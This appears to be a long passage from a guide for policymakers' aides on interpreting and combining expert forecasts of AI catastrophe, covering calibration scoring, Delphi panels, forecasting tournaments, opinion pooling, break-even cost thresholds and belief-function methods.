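### Surveys, Delphi studies and Cooke's classical model

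The common methods differ mostly in which of these steps they skip. People answer a one-off survey without training or seeing anyone else's reasons. The survey is cheap enough to reach thousands of people, but each answer reflects only a minute or two of a busy person's thought, and those who reply may be more worried about the subject than those who don't.

In a Delphi study, panelists answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, developed the method in the 1950s. It is good at showing which disagreements remain after panelists exchange arguments. But organizers usually give every panelist equal weight and don't check who estimates well.

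The mathematician Roger Cooke designed his "classical model" to find that out. Along with the real questions, the experts answer test questions whose answers the organizers know but the experts don't, such as a figure from a report that isn't out yet. For each question, the expert gives three values: a 5% point, which the expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a 50% point and a 95% point. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert gives 12, 15 and 18 billion dollars for last year's losses from some crime, and the true figure is 21 billion, it falls in the top interval.

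For a well-calibrated expert, the truth lands in the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares p, and call the shares that an expert actually gets s. The distance between them is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where an interval with no hits adds zero. With N test questions, the calibration score is

C = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2 × N × I(s, p)

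C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss the expected pattern by at least this much through bad luck.

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, each answer ten test questions. The true values fall 3, 2, 2, 3 across Ana's four intervals, so six of the ten lie outside her 90% ranges, when about one should. Her distance is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 0.751. Multiplying by 20 gives 15.0, and her calibration score is about 0.002. For Ben, the true values fall 1, 4, 5, 0. His distance is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.075. Multiplying by 20 gives 1.5, and his score is about 0.68.

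Ben could have earned that score with uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, meaning how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the organizers take the span of plausible answers and calculate rᵢ, the share of that span covered by each of the expert's intervals. The information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions. If the plausible answers always run from 0 to 100, Ana, who typically says 40, 50 and 60, scores 1.15, while Ben, who typically says 20, 50 and 80, scores 0.23.

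An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, divided by the sum of those products for the whole panel. Ana's product is 0.0018 × 1.15 = 0.002, and Ben's is 0.68 × 0.23 = 0.16. Ana's ranges are five times as informative as Ben's, but she gets about 1% of the weight and he gets 99%. Organizers often set a calibration cutoff, such as 0.05, and give no weight to anyone below it. They then use the weights to average the panel's answers to the real questions, which is one of several ways to pool estimates.

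Weighting experts by their scores does seem to help. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke reanalyzed 33 such studies, using 80% of each study's test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the result. Weighting by score did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33. Still, ten questions is a small test, so luck can affect an expert's score.

The method needs test questions that resemble the real one. Volcanologists judging past eruptions use the same knowledge they need to judge the next one. An organizer studying AI catastrophe could ask about last year's hacking losses or next month's test scores, but nobody has shown that people who do well on those questions are better at judging whether AI will kill a million people. There are no past AI catastrophes on that scale to ask about. Cooke's scoring would therefore show which panelists know the limits of their knowledge about ordinary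 AI matters. That is useful, but it doesn't justify giving one person 99% of the weight on extinction.

### What the MIT panel meant by "catastrophic"

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest Delphi study of AI risk so far. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and held three rounds in September, October and November 2025; 214 people completed all three. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from privacy loss to weapons. For each risk, panelists spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. They did this once assuming that nobody takes new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming "pragmatic," cost-effective measures. Panelists rated only the risks they knew about, so each figure comes from between 34 and 163 people.

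Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Dangerous AI capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic measures, both averages fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

These numbers cover a much broader range of outcomes than P(doom), though they look similar. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to things like democratic norms. Two panelists could both write 15% while one pictured an engineered plague and the other pictured several bad years of fraud.

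Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion in losses, then raised it to $100 billion after pilot tests because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in losses every year. The FBI counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and that includes only losses reported to one country's police. Worldwide losses could pass $100 billion without anyone dying.

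The figures also can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe, because one disaster could count under several overlapping categories. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the figures this way and didn't ask for a combined figure.

The panel's estimates may also be too high. Experts could nominate themselves, and they rated only their own specialties, where people tend to see the most danger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both points and note that AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than proven forecasters. They also reported averages, which a few very high answers can raise.

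MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the finding about 18 of 24 risks and defines "catastrophic" further down, so an aide in a hurry could copy the number and miss the threshold. An accurate sentence would be long, because every clause changes what the number means: "In late 2025, a panel of AI risk specialists estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 if nobody took new measures."

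### The surveys and the 2022 tournament

Before the MIT study, lawmakers mostly heard figures from two older efforts. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 respondents and is probably the source of most claims about what "AI researchers think."

The most useful lesson from the AI Impacts survey is that wording can greatly change experts' forecasts. The survey asked some people when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for all tasks and in 2116 for all occupations, although the dates ought to be close because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts also reported very different answers to the two questions in earlier years.

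The extinction questions had a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another group was asked about the same outcome caused specifically by human inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, but naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture. An aide could quote either figure, and one is twice the other.

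AI Impacts' *FAQ* attributes doubts about the survey's method to misunderstandings. The sample is large enough to rule out the worry that the answers come from a handful of activists, but its size doesn't address concerns about how the questions were worded.

Surveys also mix forecasts with opinions about policy. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half the AI researchers in a recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher can favor that while putting the risk of disaster at 1%, or oppose it while putting the risk at 20%, so a lawmaker can learn from this result what researchers want but very little about how likely they think the harm is.

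In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They spent months on questions about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They wrote out their reasons and could earn money by persuading each other.

Few forecasters changed their minds, and at the end the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2030, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The Forecasting Research Institute later had skeptics and worried experts work together to find out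 why they disagreed.

### How the forecasts turned out

By 2025 the organizers could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results, which suggest that track records won't settle the argument about AI risk.

Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. AI systems scored much higher than most participants had expected on three benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across these four questions, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

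Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public. Neither beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's.

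The most relevant finding for lawmakers is that participants who did best on the 38 short-term questions were no more or less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than those who did worst. Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence a novice can get, but here they don't favor either side. The result also leaves Cooke's method without the link between short-term accuracy and long-term forecasts that it would need for this question.

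More recent forecasts have gone wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

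Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he has some stake in the verdict, but he lists his own misses too, including the 7% chance he gave to the mathematics result by the end of 2027. He found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic but closer than nearly everyone else. That fits poorly with the 25% grade Microsoft's assistant gave the industry's past predictions. Forecasts of slow-moving things held up better. Todd and most of the others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

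Forecasters are struggling to stay ahead of AI progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to predict the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, with the survey still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3.1 hours (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI as an anomaly, a field in which techniques that work well elsewhere break down every year.

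Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve have not necessarily underestimated the risk of catastrophe, since they could still be right that people will keep AI under control. But many low estimates of that risk rest partly on an expectation of slow progress, which has a poor track record.

### What the newest panel expects

The same institute now surveys its panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and superforecasters about once a month. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely a catastrophe would be at different speeds of AI progress. If AI remained a capable assistant through 2030, the median expert gave a 1% chance that it would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. If AI matched or surpassed the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figure was 5%. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%.

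Splitting the question this way helps a briefer separate disagreement about how fast AI will advance from disagreement about how dangerous it will be. A lawmaker who has watched AI progress exceed forecasts for two years can look directly at the column for rapid progress.

The panel also forecast a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. The experts gave a 2% chance to the death of a tenth of humanity, in a question that made no assumption about speed. The figures below are all for some kind of AI disaster.

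| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk specialists, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
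| Expert panel, 2026 | More than 10% of humanity dies | 2050 | 2% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | At least 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | 0.01% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

For 2030, the MIT panel's top estimate is 21.5%, about 70 times the newest expert panel's 0.3%. Much of that gap comes from the panels defining the event differently, though they also had different members. A briefing that presented these figures as the range of expert opinion would suggest a large disagreement, when the real one may be fairly small.

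Even careful organizers sometimes misreport forecasts. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe one example. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. The institute presented those shares as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity, and changed its wording after readers objected.

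Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also published forecasts by AI models. In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models gave a median probability of 0.47% that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, and 6% by 2050. The 2050 median is three times the human experts' figure, and individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, so their forecasts deserve some attention. But the models have probably learned from the same published forecasts and arguments as everyone else, so an aide should hesitate to count their forecasts as new, independent evidence.

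### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think lawmakers should ignore most of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they start from the principle that a state owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom. A forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't provide one unless the forecaster can show where the number came from.

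Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to arrive at a probability that AI will wipe out humanity. The first is to use past events, as an insurer does when it estimates the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers. But they argue that no past event is similar enough, and that the Industrial Revolution and the extinction of other species can't show whether people will lose control of a superintelligence. The second is to reason from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with the frequency of small impacts. No such theory exists for AI. The third is the forecaster's own judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2022 tournament where, despite the care taken, a high estimate from the AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate from the superforecasters. When they read the participants' reasons, they found the kind of speculation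 that anyone might offer.

Forecasters can earn trust on elections through their records, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is just as good but never says less than 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million disaster 10,000 times too likely. Yet the two would give identical forecasts for nearly all events, and their scores would barely differ on the rest. A judge would need around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure of telling them apart.

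They also suspect that the estimates are biased upward. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some in the AI safety community treat a high P(doom) as a sign of commitment. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to guess high.

These probabilities would be harmless if people used them only to express worry, but cost-benefit analysis multiplies them by the size of the possible harm. Even a 1% chance of billions of deaths can then justify almost any measure, including a halt to AI development. Policymakers also interpret the numbers differently from the people who estimate them. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, put her P(doom) at 15% and called herself an optimist. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to ignore surveys that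 only average researchers' guesses, to reject restrictions on AI development, and to choose policies that do good even if the risk is negligible.

A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that it would increase the danger, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. The reader also thought that good policies should hold up whether the risk is high or low. A footnote in the essay partly answers this by putting the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom, but that is a view about liberty that forecasting can't settle. A lawmaker who thinks the government's first job is to keep people alive may put the burden on the companies.

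The essay also opens with an implicit probability. It argues that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasions. Governments don't worry because everyone thinks an invasion extremely unlikely, though nobody has asked a panel of experts. Lawmakers who refuse to look at estimates of AI risk will still act on the estimate they already hold.

Evidence since 2024 has both supported and weakened Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Forecasters' short-term accuracy has shown no link to their long-term views, as the two would have predicted. But they also thought AI milestones were more feasible to forecast than the risk, and that superforecasters deserved more trust on the risk than AI experts, if anyone did. Both groups forecast milestones badly, and the superforecasters did worse. The usual error was to expect too little from AI, which is hard to reconcile with the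 idea that the field is carried away by its own excitement. Elsewhere, crowds of forecasters have a good record. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that about a million resolved forecasts on four platforms generally matched what happened in 12 subject areas, with systematic bias in some of the most consequential ones.

Another reader pointed out that AI, unlike an asteroid, has no natural level of risk that humans can then reduce, because the companies that build it also try to make it controllable, if only to sell it. A forecast therefore includes a guess about how hard people will try to control AI, and careful wording only partly solves this problem. Saeri and colleagues ran into it when they asked about "pragmatic" measures. They deliberately kept the description short and admit that panelists may have imagined quite different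 policies.

An aide who accepts much of this can still make some use of the numbers by asking how high the probability would have to be for a policy to be worth its cost. Suppose a reporting rule costs $100 million and would cut the chance of a $100 billion loss by a tenth. It breaks even if that chance is 1%, because 1% × 10% × $100 billion is $100 million. The member doesn't have to choose between 2% and 20%, since the rule is worth having at either. A moratorium that costs hundreds of billions needs a much higher probability or a much larger disaster, so the answer depends on which expert the member believes. The one-tenth reduction is also a guess, and few of the panels have asked about it.

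## Combining conflicting estimates or keeping them apart

In one study, skeptical experts put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and worried experts put it at 25%. A lawmaker who hears both numbers will often ask for a single figure. An aide has at least two respectable ways to combine them, and the results can lead to opposite votes.

### Two averages

The simplest method, linear pooling, is to add the estimates and divide by two:

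(0.1% + 25%) / 2 = 12.55%, or about 12.6%

An aide who trusts one group more can give it a larger weight, as long as the weights add up to one.

The other common method, logarithmic pooling, averages the odds instead. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p), so 0.1% is 1 to 999 and 25% is 1 to 3. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 1/54.7

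Odds convert back to a probability by the formula odds / (1 + odds), which gives 1/55.7, or about 1.8%.

Neither group believes either number. The 12.6% is half the worried group's estimate and 126 times the skeptics', while the 1.8% is about a fourteenth of the worried group's and 18 times the skeptics'. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan draws on decades of collecting estimates from climate scientists and others, and generally prefers to show the range of judgments without combining them. He warns that the combined result "may not adequately represent anyone's judgment" when experts have very different ideas of how the world works.

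The linear pool is most affected by the highest estimate, while the lowest has a large effect on the logarithmic pool. If the skeptics had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would barely move, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 1.8% to 0.6%. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that no realistic track record can show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks, so the logarithmic pool depends heavily on differences between tiny estimates that nobody can check. A single estimate of 0% would bring the logarithmic pool to 0%, regardless of the other estimates.

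### Which average suits which dispute

*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea whom to trust. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability is the average, 5.5%. This kind of averaging, called linear pooling, suits disputes like this, where one side's whole view is probably right and the other's wrong.

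Logarithmic pooling makes more sense when the experts have all weighed every consideration and reached different conclusions. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) interprets it as averaging the experts' evidence. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on 69 geopolitical questions that 1,300 forecasters had answered, and logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, beat both the plain average and the median. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that this may be because the method gives more weight to low probabilities. But the comparison was possible only because the answers to those questions eventually became known, so nobody can repeat it for human extinction.

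Averaging and logarithmic pooling also each fail a consistency test that the other passes. Suppose a new test result is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. An aide who updates both groups' estimates and then averages them gets about 25%, while one who averages first and then updates gets 30%. Logarithmic pooling gives 5.2% in either order.

Logarithmic pooling can give the wrong total when experts break a risk into parts. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% from an engineered pandemic and 9% from loss of control, and another puts them at 9% and 1%. If the two events can't both happen, both experts put the total at 10%. Pooling each part separately and adding the results gives only about 6%. No formula passes both tests, according to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022). Some statisticians accept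 this because a pooled number isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one.

Dietrich and List (2014) conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the right way to combine estimates depends on what the combined number is for. They defend linear pooling as a fair compromise among the experts, but not as the best reading of the evidence, which is what a lawmaker usually wants.

### The probability at which a policy pays off

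The choice of method matters only for some decisions. Suppose a program costs $5 billion and would remove a tenth of the loss from a $1 trillion disaster. Let p be the chance of the disaster, C the cost of the program and A the loss it avoids if the disaster happens, here $100 billion. Without the program, the expected loss is p × L, where L is the full trillion. With it, the expected loss plus the cost is C + p × (L − A). The program is worth having when the second sum is smaller, which simplifies to

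p > C / A

The program costs $5 billion and would prevent a $100 billion loss, so it breaks even if the probability of that loss is 5%. At 12.6%, it avoids an expected $12.6 billion, far more than it costs. At 1.8%, it avoids an expected $1.8 billion, less than it costs. The two averages use the same experts' estimates but lead to opposite recommendations.

The next table shows the advice for programs that would all avoid the same $100 billion but differ in cost.

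| Cost | Threshold | Skeptics (0.1%) | Logarithmic pool (1.8%) | Linear pool (12.6%) | Worried group (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 0.05% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $500 million | 0.5% | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $5 billion | 5% | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| $20 billion | 20% | No | No | No | Yes |
| $50 billion | 50% | No | No | No | No |

The choice of pooling method affects the decision only for programs that cost between $1.8 billion and $12.6 billion. The two groups would make the same decision about a program that costs $50 million or one that costs $50 billion, even though their risk estimates differ by a factor of 250.

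A briefer can therefore leave out the pooled numbers and write, "This program pays for itself if the chance of the disaster is above 5%. The skeptics put it at 0.1% and the worried group at 25%." The member can see that the vote depends on which group is closer to the truth, and that changing the worried group's figure from 25% to 15% wouldn't affect it. In a real memo, the probability and the loss would have to describe the same event. The study's figures are for an existential catastrophe, and the trillion-dollar loss used here is a stand-in to keep the arithmetic simple.

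Economists call this break-even analysis and use it for other rare disasters. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, for example, calculates how many terrorist attacks a year would have to occur without countermeasures for the spending on them to make sense.

### What the threshold leaves out

The formula gives a dollar lost in a catastrophe the same weight as any other dollar, but most people give it more. Homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires because a fire would ruin them. If Congress were willing to pay twice the expected loss to avoid a trillion-dollar disaster, the threshold would fall to 2.5%. At three times the expected loss, it would fall to about 1.7%, and the program would be worth funding even under the logarithmic pool.

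Some losses are also permanent. A country can rebuild after a financial crash, but nobody recovers from extinction, and a dollar figure for it is close to meaningless. When the harm would be permanent and Congress could repeal the policy the next year, there is a reason to act below the threshold. That reason is weaker if the policy would also be hard to reverse.

Even ordinary deaths are hard to value in dollars. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* favors the usual $6 million to $7 million per life, but reports that a study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested doubling that figure for deaths from terrorism. Doubling the value of everything a program protects halves its threshold.

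The loss figure also covers only disasters that someone has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that for the most advanced AI, nobody can list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each a probability. It recommends systematically inventing plausible catastrophes and having analysts assign a loss and a probability to each. That would improve the loss figure, though the list of catastrophes would still be incomplete.

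The threshold also depends on the guess that the program would remove a tenth of the loss. If the program avoided only $20 billion of loss, the threshold would be 25%, the same as the worried group's estimate. People who think AI will be very hard to control may also doubt that a modest program would help much, so an aide should ask each group how much the program would help as well as how large the risk is.

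### Lohn's three numbers

Both averages assume that one number can express each expert's view. Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that it can't. Lohn wants experts to give three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen (C), how certain they are that it won't (N), and how much they don't know (I).

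Lohn explains this with a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. So C, the share of sides known to have a star, is 1/6. N, the share known to be blank, is 2/6, and I, the unknown share, is 3/6. The "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one. Its "plausibility" is 4/6, because only two sides are known to be blank. Someone who had to state a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three known sides has a star. In general, belief is C, plausibility is 1 − N, and Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance (I).

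Very different probabilities can therefore rest on the same belief in catastrophe. Lohn constructs this example for the skeptics and the worried group:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Worried group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

The two groups find the case for catastrophe equally weak, but they disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. If real experts disagreed like this, lawmakers would learn little from another argument about how AI might kill everyone. It would be more useful to ask the skeptics why they are so sure it won't.

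The example shows only what the groups could have thought, because nobody asked them for three numbers. Lohn expects that their beliefs did differ, based on the reasons they gave. The match also depends on his formula for probability, which assumes that the unknown sides of the die are like the known ones. If ignorance were split evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, the same rows would give about 25% for the skeptics and 50% for the worried group.

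### Dempster's and Yager's rules

Belief and plausibility come from a theory that the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed. The theory has its own methods for combining experts' estimates, and Lohn works through two of these methods with imaginary experts who put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%.

Suppose both experts claim to know everything relevant, so that their remaining 85% and 80% are certainty that no catastrophe will happen. Multiplying their numbers gives four combinations:

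| | B: catastrophe (0.20) | B: no catastrophe (0.80) |
|---|---|---|
| **A: catastrophe (0.15)** | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| **A: no catastrophe (0.85)** | 0.17 | 0.68 |

The experts agree on catastrophe in 0.03 of the total and on no catastrophe in 0.68. They contradict each other in the other two boxes, which add up to 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29.

Yager's rule counts the 0.29 of conflict as ignorance, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides what is left by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. Belief is then 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042, and plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains.

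If both experts instead have no evidence against a catastrophe, the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance. Their evidence doesn't conflict, so both rules give a combined belief of 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 0.32 and a plausibility of 1. The same two estimates, 15% and 20%, can therefore give a combined belief of 3%, 4% or 32%, depending mostly on whether the experts meant the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe or as ignorance.

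Dempster's rule combines estimates of 15% and 20% into 4%, which is lower than either, because it treats both as evidence against catastrophe. They would be for someone who started at 50%, but few people start there on a disaster that has never happened. If both experts had started at 1% and separate evidence had moved them up to 15% and 20%, the combined evidence would justify about 81%. Dietrich and List make the same point with a climate panel. If each scientist's private evidence raised the probability of an unlikely event to 90%, the panel should be more than 90% sure. An aide who combines independent experts' estimates needs to ask each expert what probability they started from.

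Lohn also treats both experts as only 30% reliable, which scales down the weight they give to each outcome and assigns the remainder to ignorance. The belief in catastrophe is then 0.078 under Dempster's rule and 0.076 under Yager's. Discounting the experts nearly doubles the belief under Dempster's rule, because most of the weight it removes had been on there being no catastrophe.

### When the experts read the same papers

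Both rules multiply the experts' numbers together, which makes sense only if each expert brings separate evidence. Otherwise they count the same evidence more than once, as in Goldman's guru example. If one expert has a 15% belief in catastrophe and assigns the other 85% to ignorance, and nine followers repeat the same numbers, Dempster's rule raises the belief from 15% to 80%, though the aide has learned nothing new.

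For experts who read the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling of the three numbers. With the 30% reliability from before, expert A has C = 0.045, N = 0.255 and I = 0.7, and expert B has 0.06, 0.24 and 0.7. Multiplying each pair and taking the square root gives 0.052, 0.247 and 0.7. Rescaling these to add up to one leaves a combined belief (C) of 0.052, which is between the experts' own. Pooling ten experts with identical numbers would return those same numbers.

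Copied opinions still matter when someone else disagrees. If a guru and nine followers face one independent skeptic and everyone gets equal weight, the guru's view gets ten elevenths of the total. The aide has to find the followers and reduce their weight before combining the estimates. Most experts, like Hubinger and Marks, share some but not all of their evidence. Dietrich and List analyze only the cases where experts share all their evidence or none beyond a common background.

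In *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM*, Ha-Duong (2008) sorted 16 climate experts into schools of thought, as a compromise between combining their opinions and keeping them apart. He combined opinions within each school using a cautious rule, then combined the schools using a different rule that doesn't require them all to be right. A briefer can do something similar without the mathematics by giving one range for each school.

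### Can a lawmaker act on belief?

Lohn admits that it is an important shortcoming that different rules give different results, that no rule is always best, and that some cases produce paradoxes. In the best-known paradox, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one investigator is 99% sure that a cyberattack caused a blackout and gives a 1% chance to a squirrel. Another is 99% sure that it was a storm and also gives 1% to a squirrel. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree on and concludes that it was certainly the squirrel.

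The three numbers are also guesses. Lohn says lawmakers should be as skeptical of them as of probabilities, and notes that analysts have had less practice with them. His main argument for them is that they communicate risk better, but that is uncertain too. A claim that nobody has studied has a plausibility near 100% because there is no evidence against it, and a hurried reader could easily take "99.85% plausible" to mean "almost certain." Lohn expects "alarmingly large" plausibility numbers may lead to more aggressive policy.

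The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises a deeper objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argues that belief is the probability that the evidence proves a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right, so he has a 50% chance. But Paul's belief that he will win is zero, because without knowing the filling, neither side of the coin proves it. If Mary tells him the filling, his belief rises to 50%, whichever filling it is. If Paul acted on belief, he would pay Mary for information that doesn't change his odds. Pearl concludes that such beliefs "cannot serve as a basis for rational decisions."

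In Lohn's table, the 5% threshold lies between belief and plausibility for both groups, so a member can't decide from those two numbers whether to fund the $5 billion program. The member has to go back to a probability, and so to the 0.1% and the 25%. Lohn quotes Pearl praising belief functions as a "rich language" for describing evidence, but Pearl goes on to say that the methods for combining evidence can't use that richness.

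Shafer (1992) replied by basing the theory on a witness who is only partly reliable. An aide is in a similar position, since it is often easier to judge whether a witness is dependable than whether AI will escape control. Pearl noticed that people often talk the way the theory describes. Someone who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants listeners to take the claim more seriously, even listeners who already thought it more than 20% likely. An aide who writes that down as a 20% probability may misstate what the expert meant.

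Lohn's most practical suggestion, which needs no formulas, is that lawmakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the catastrophe. More research would barely change a 25% estimate based on good evidence but could completely change one based on almost none, so the answers would help a member decide whether to fund more testing before voting on anything larger.

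## Adversarial collaboration: finding what divides the experts

An aide may know two experts' estimates, and how strong each thinks the evidence is, without knowing why they disagree. In an adversarial collaboration, people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why. They agree in advance on the question, the test and what each possible result would mean, which makes it harder for anyone to explain the result away afterward.

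The psychologist Daniel Kahneman championed adversarial collaboration. He disagreed with another psychologist, Ralph Hertwig, about an error in reasoning. Many people who read a description of Linda, a politically active woman, say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 such women fit each description and worded the question clearly. He and Kahneman designed experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the results jointly in 2001.

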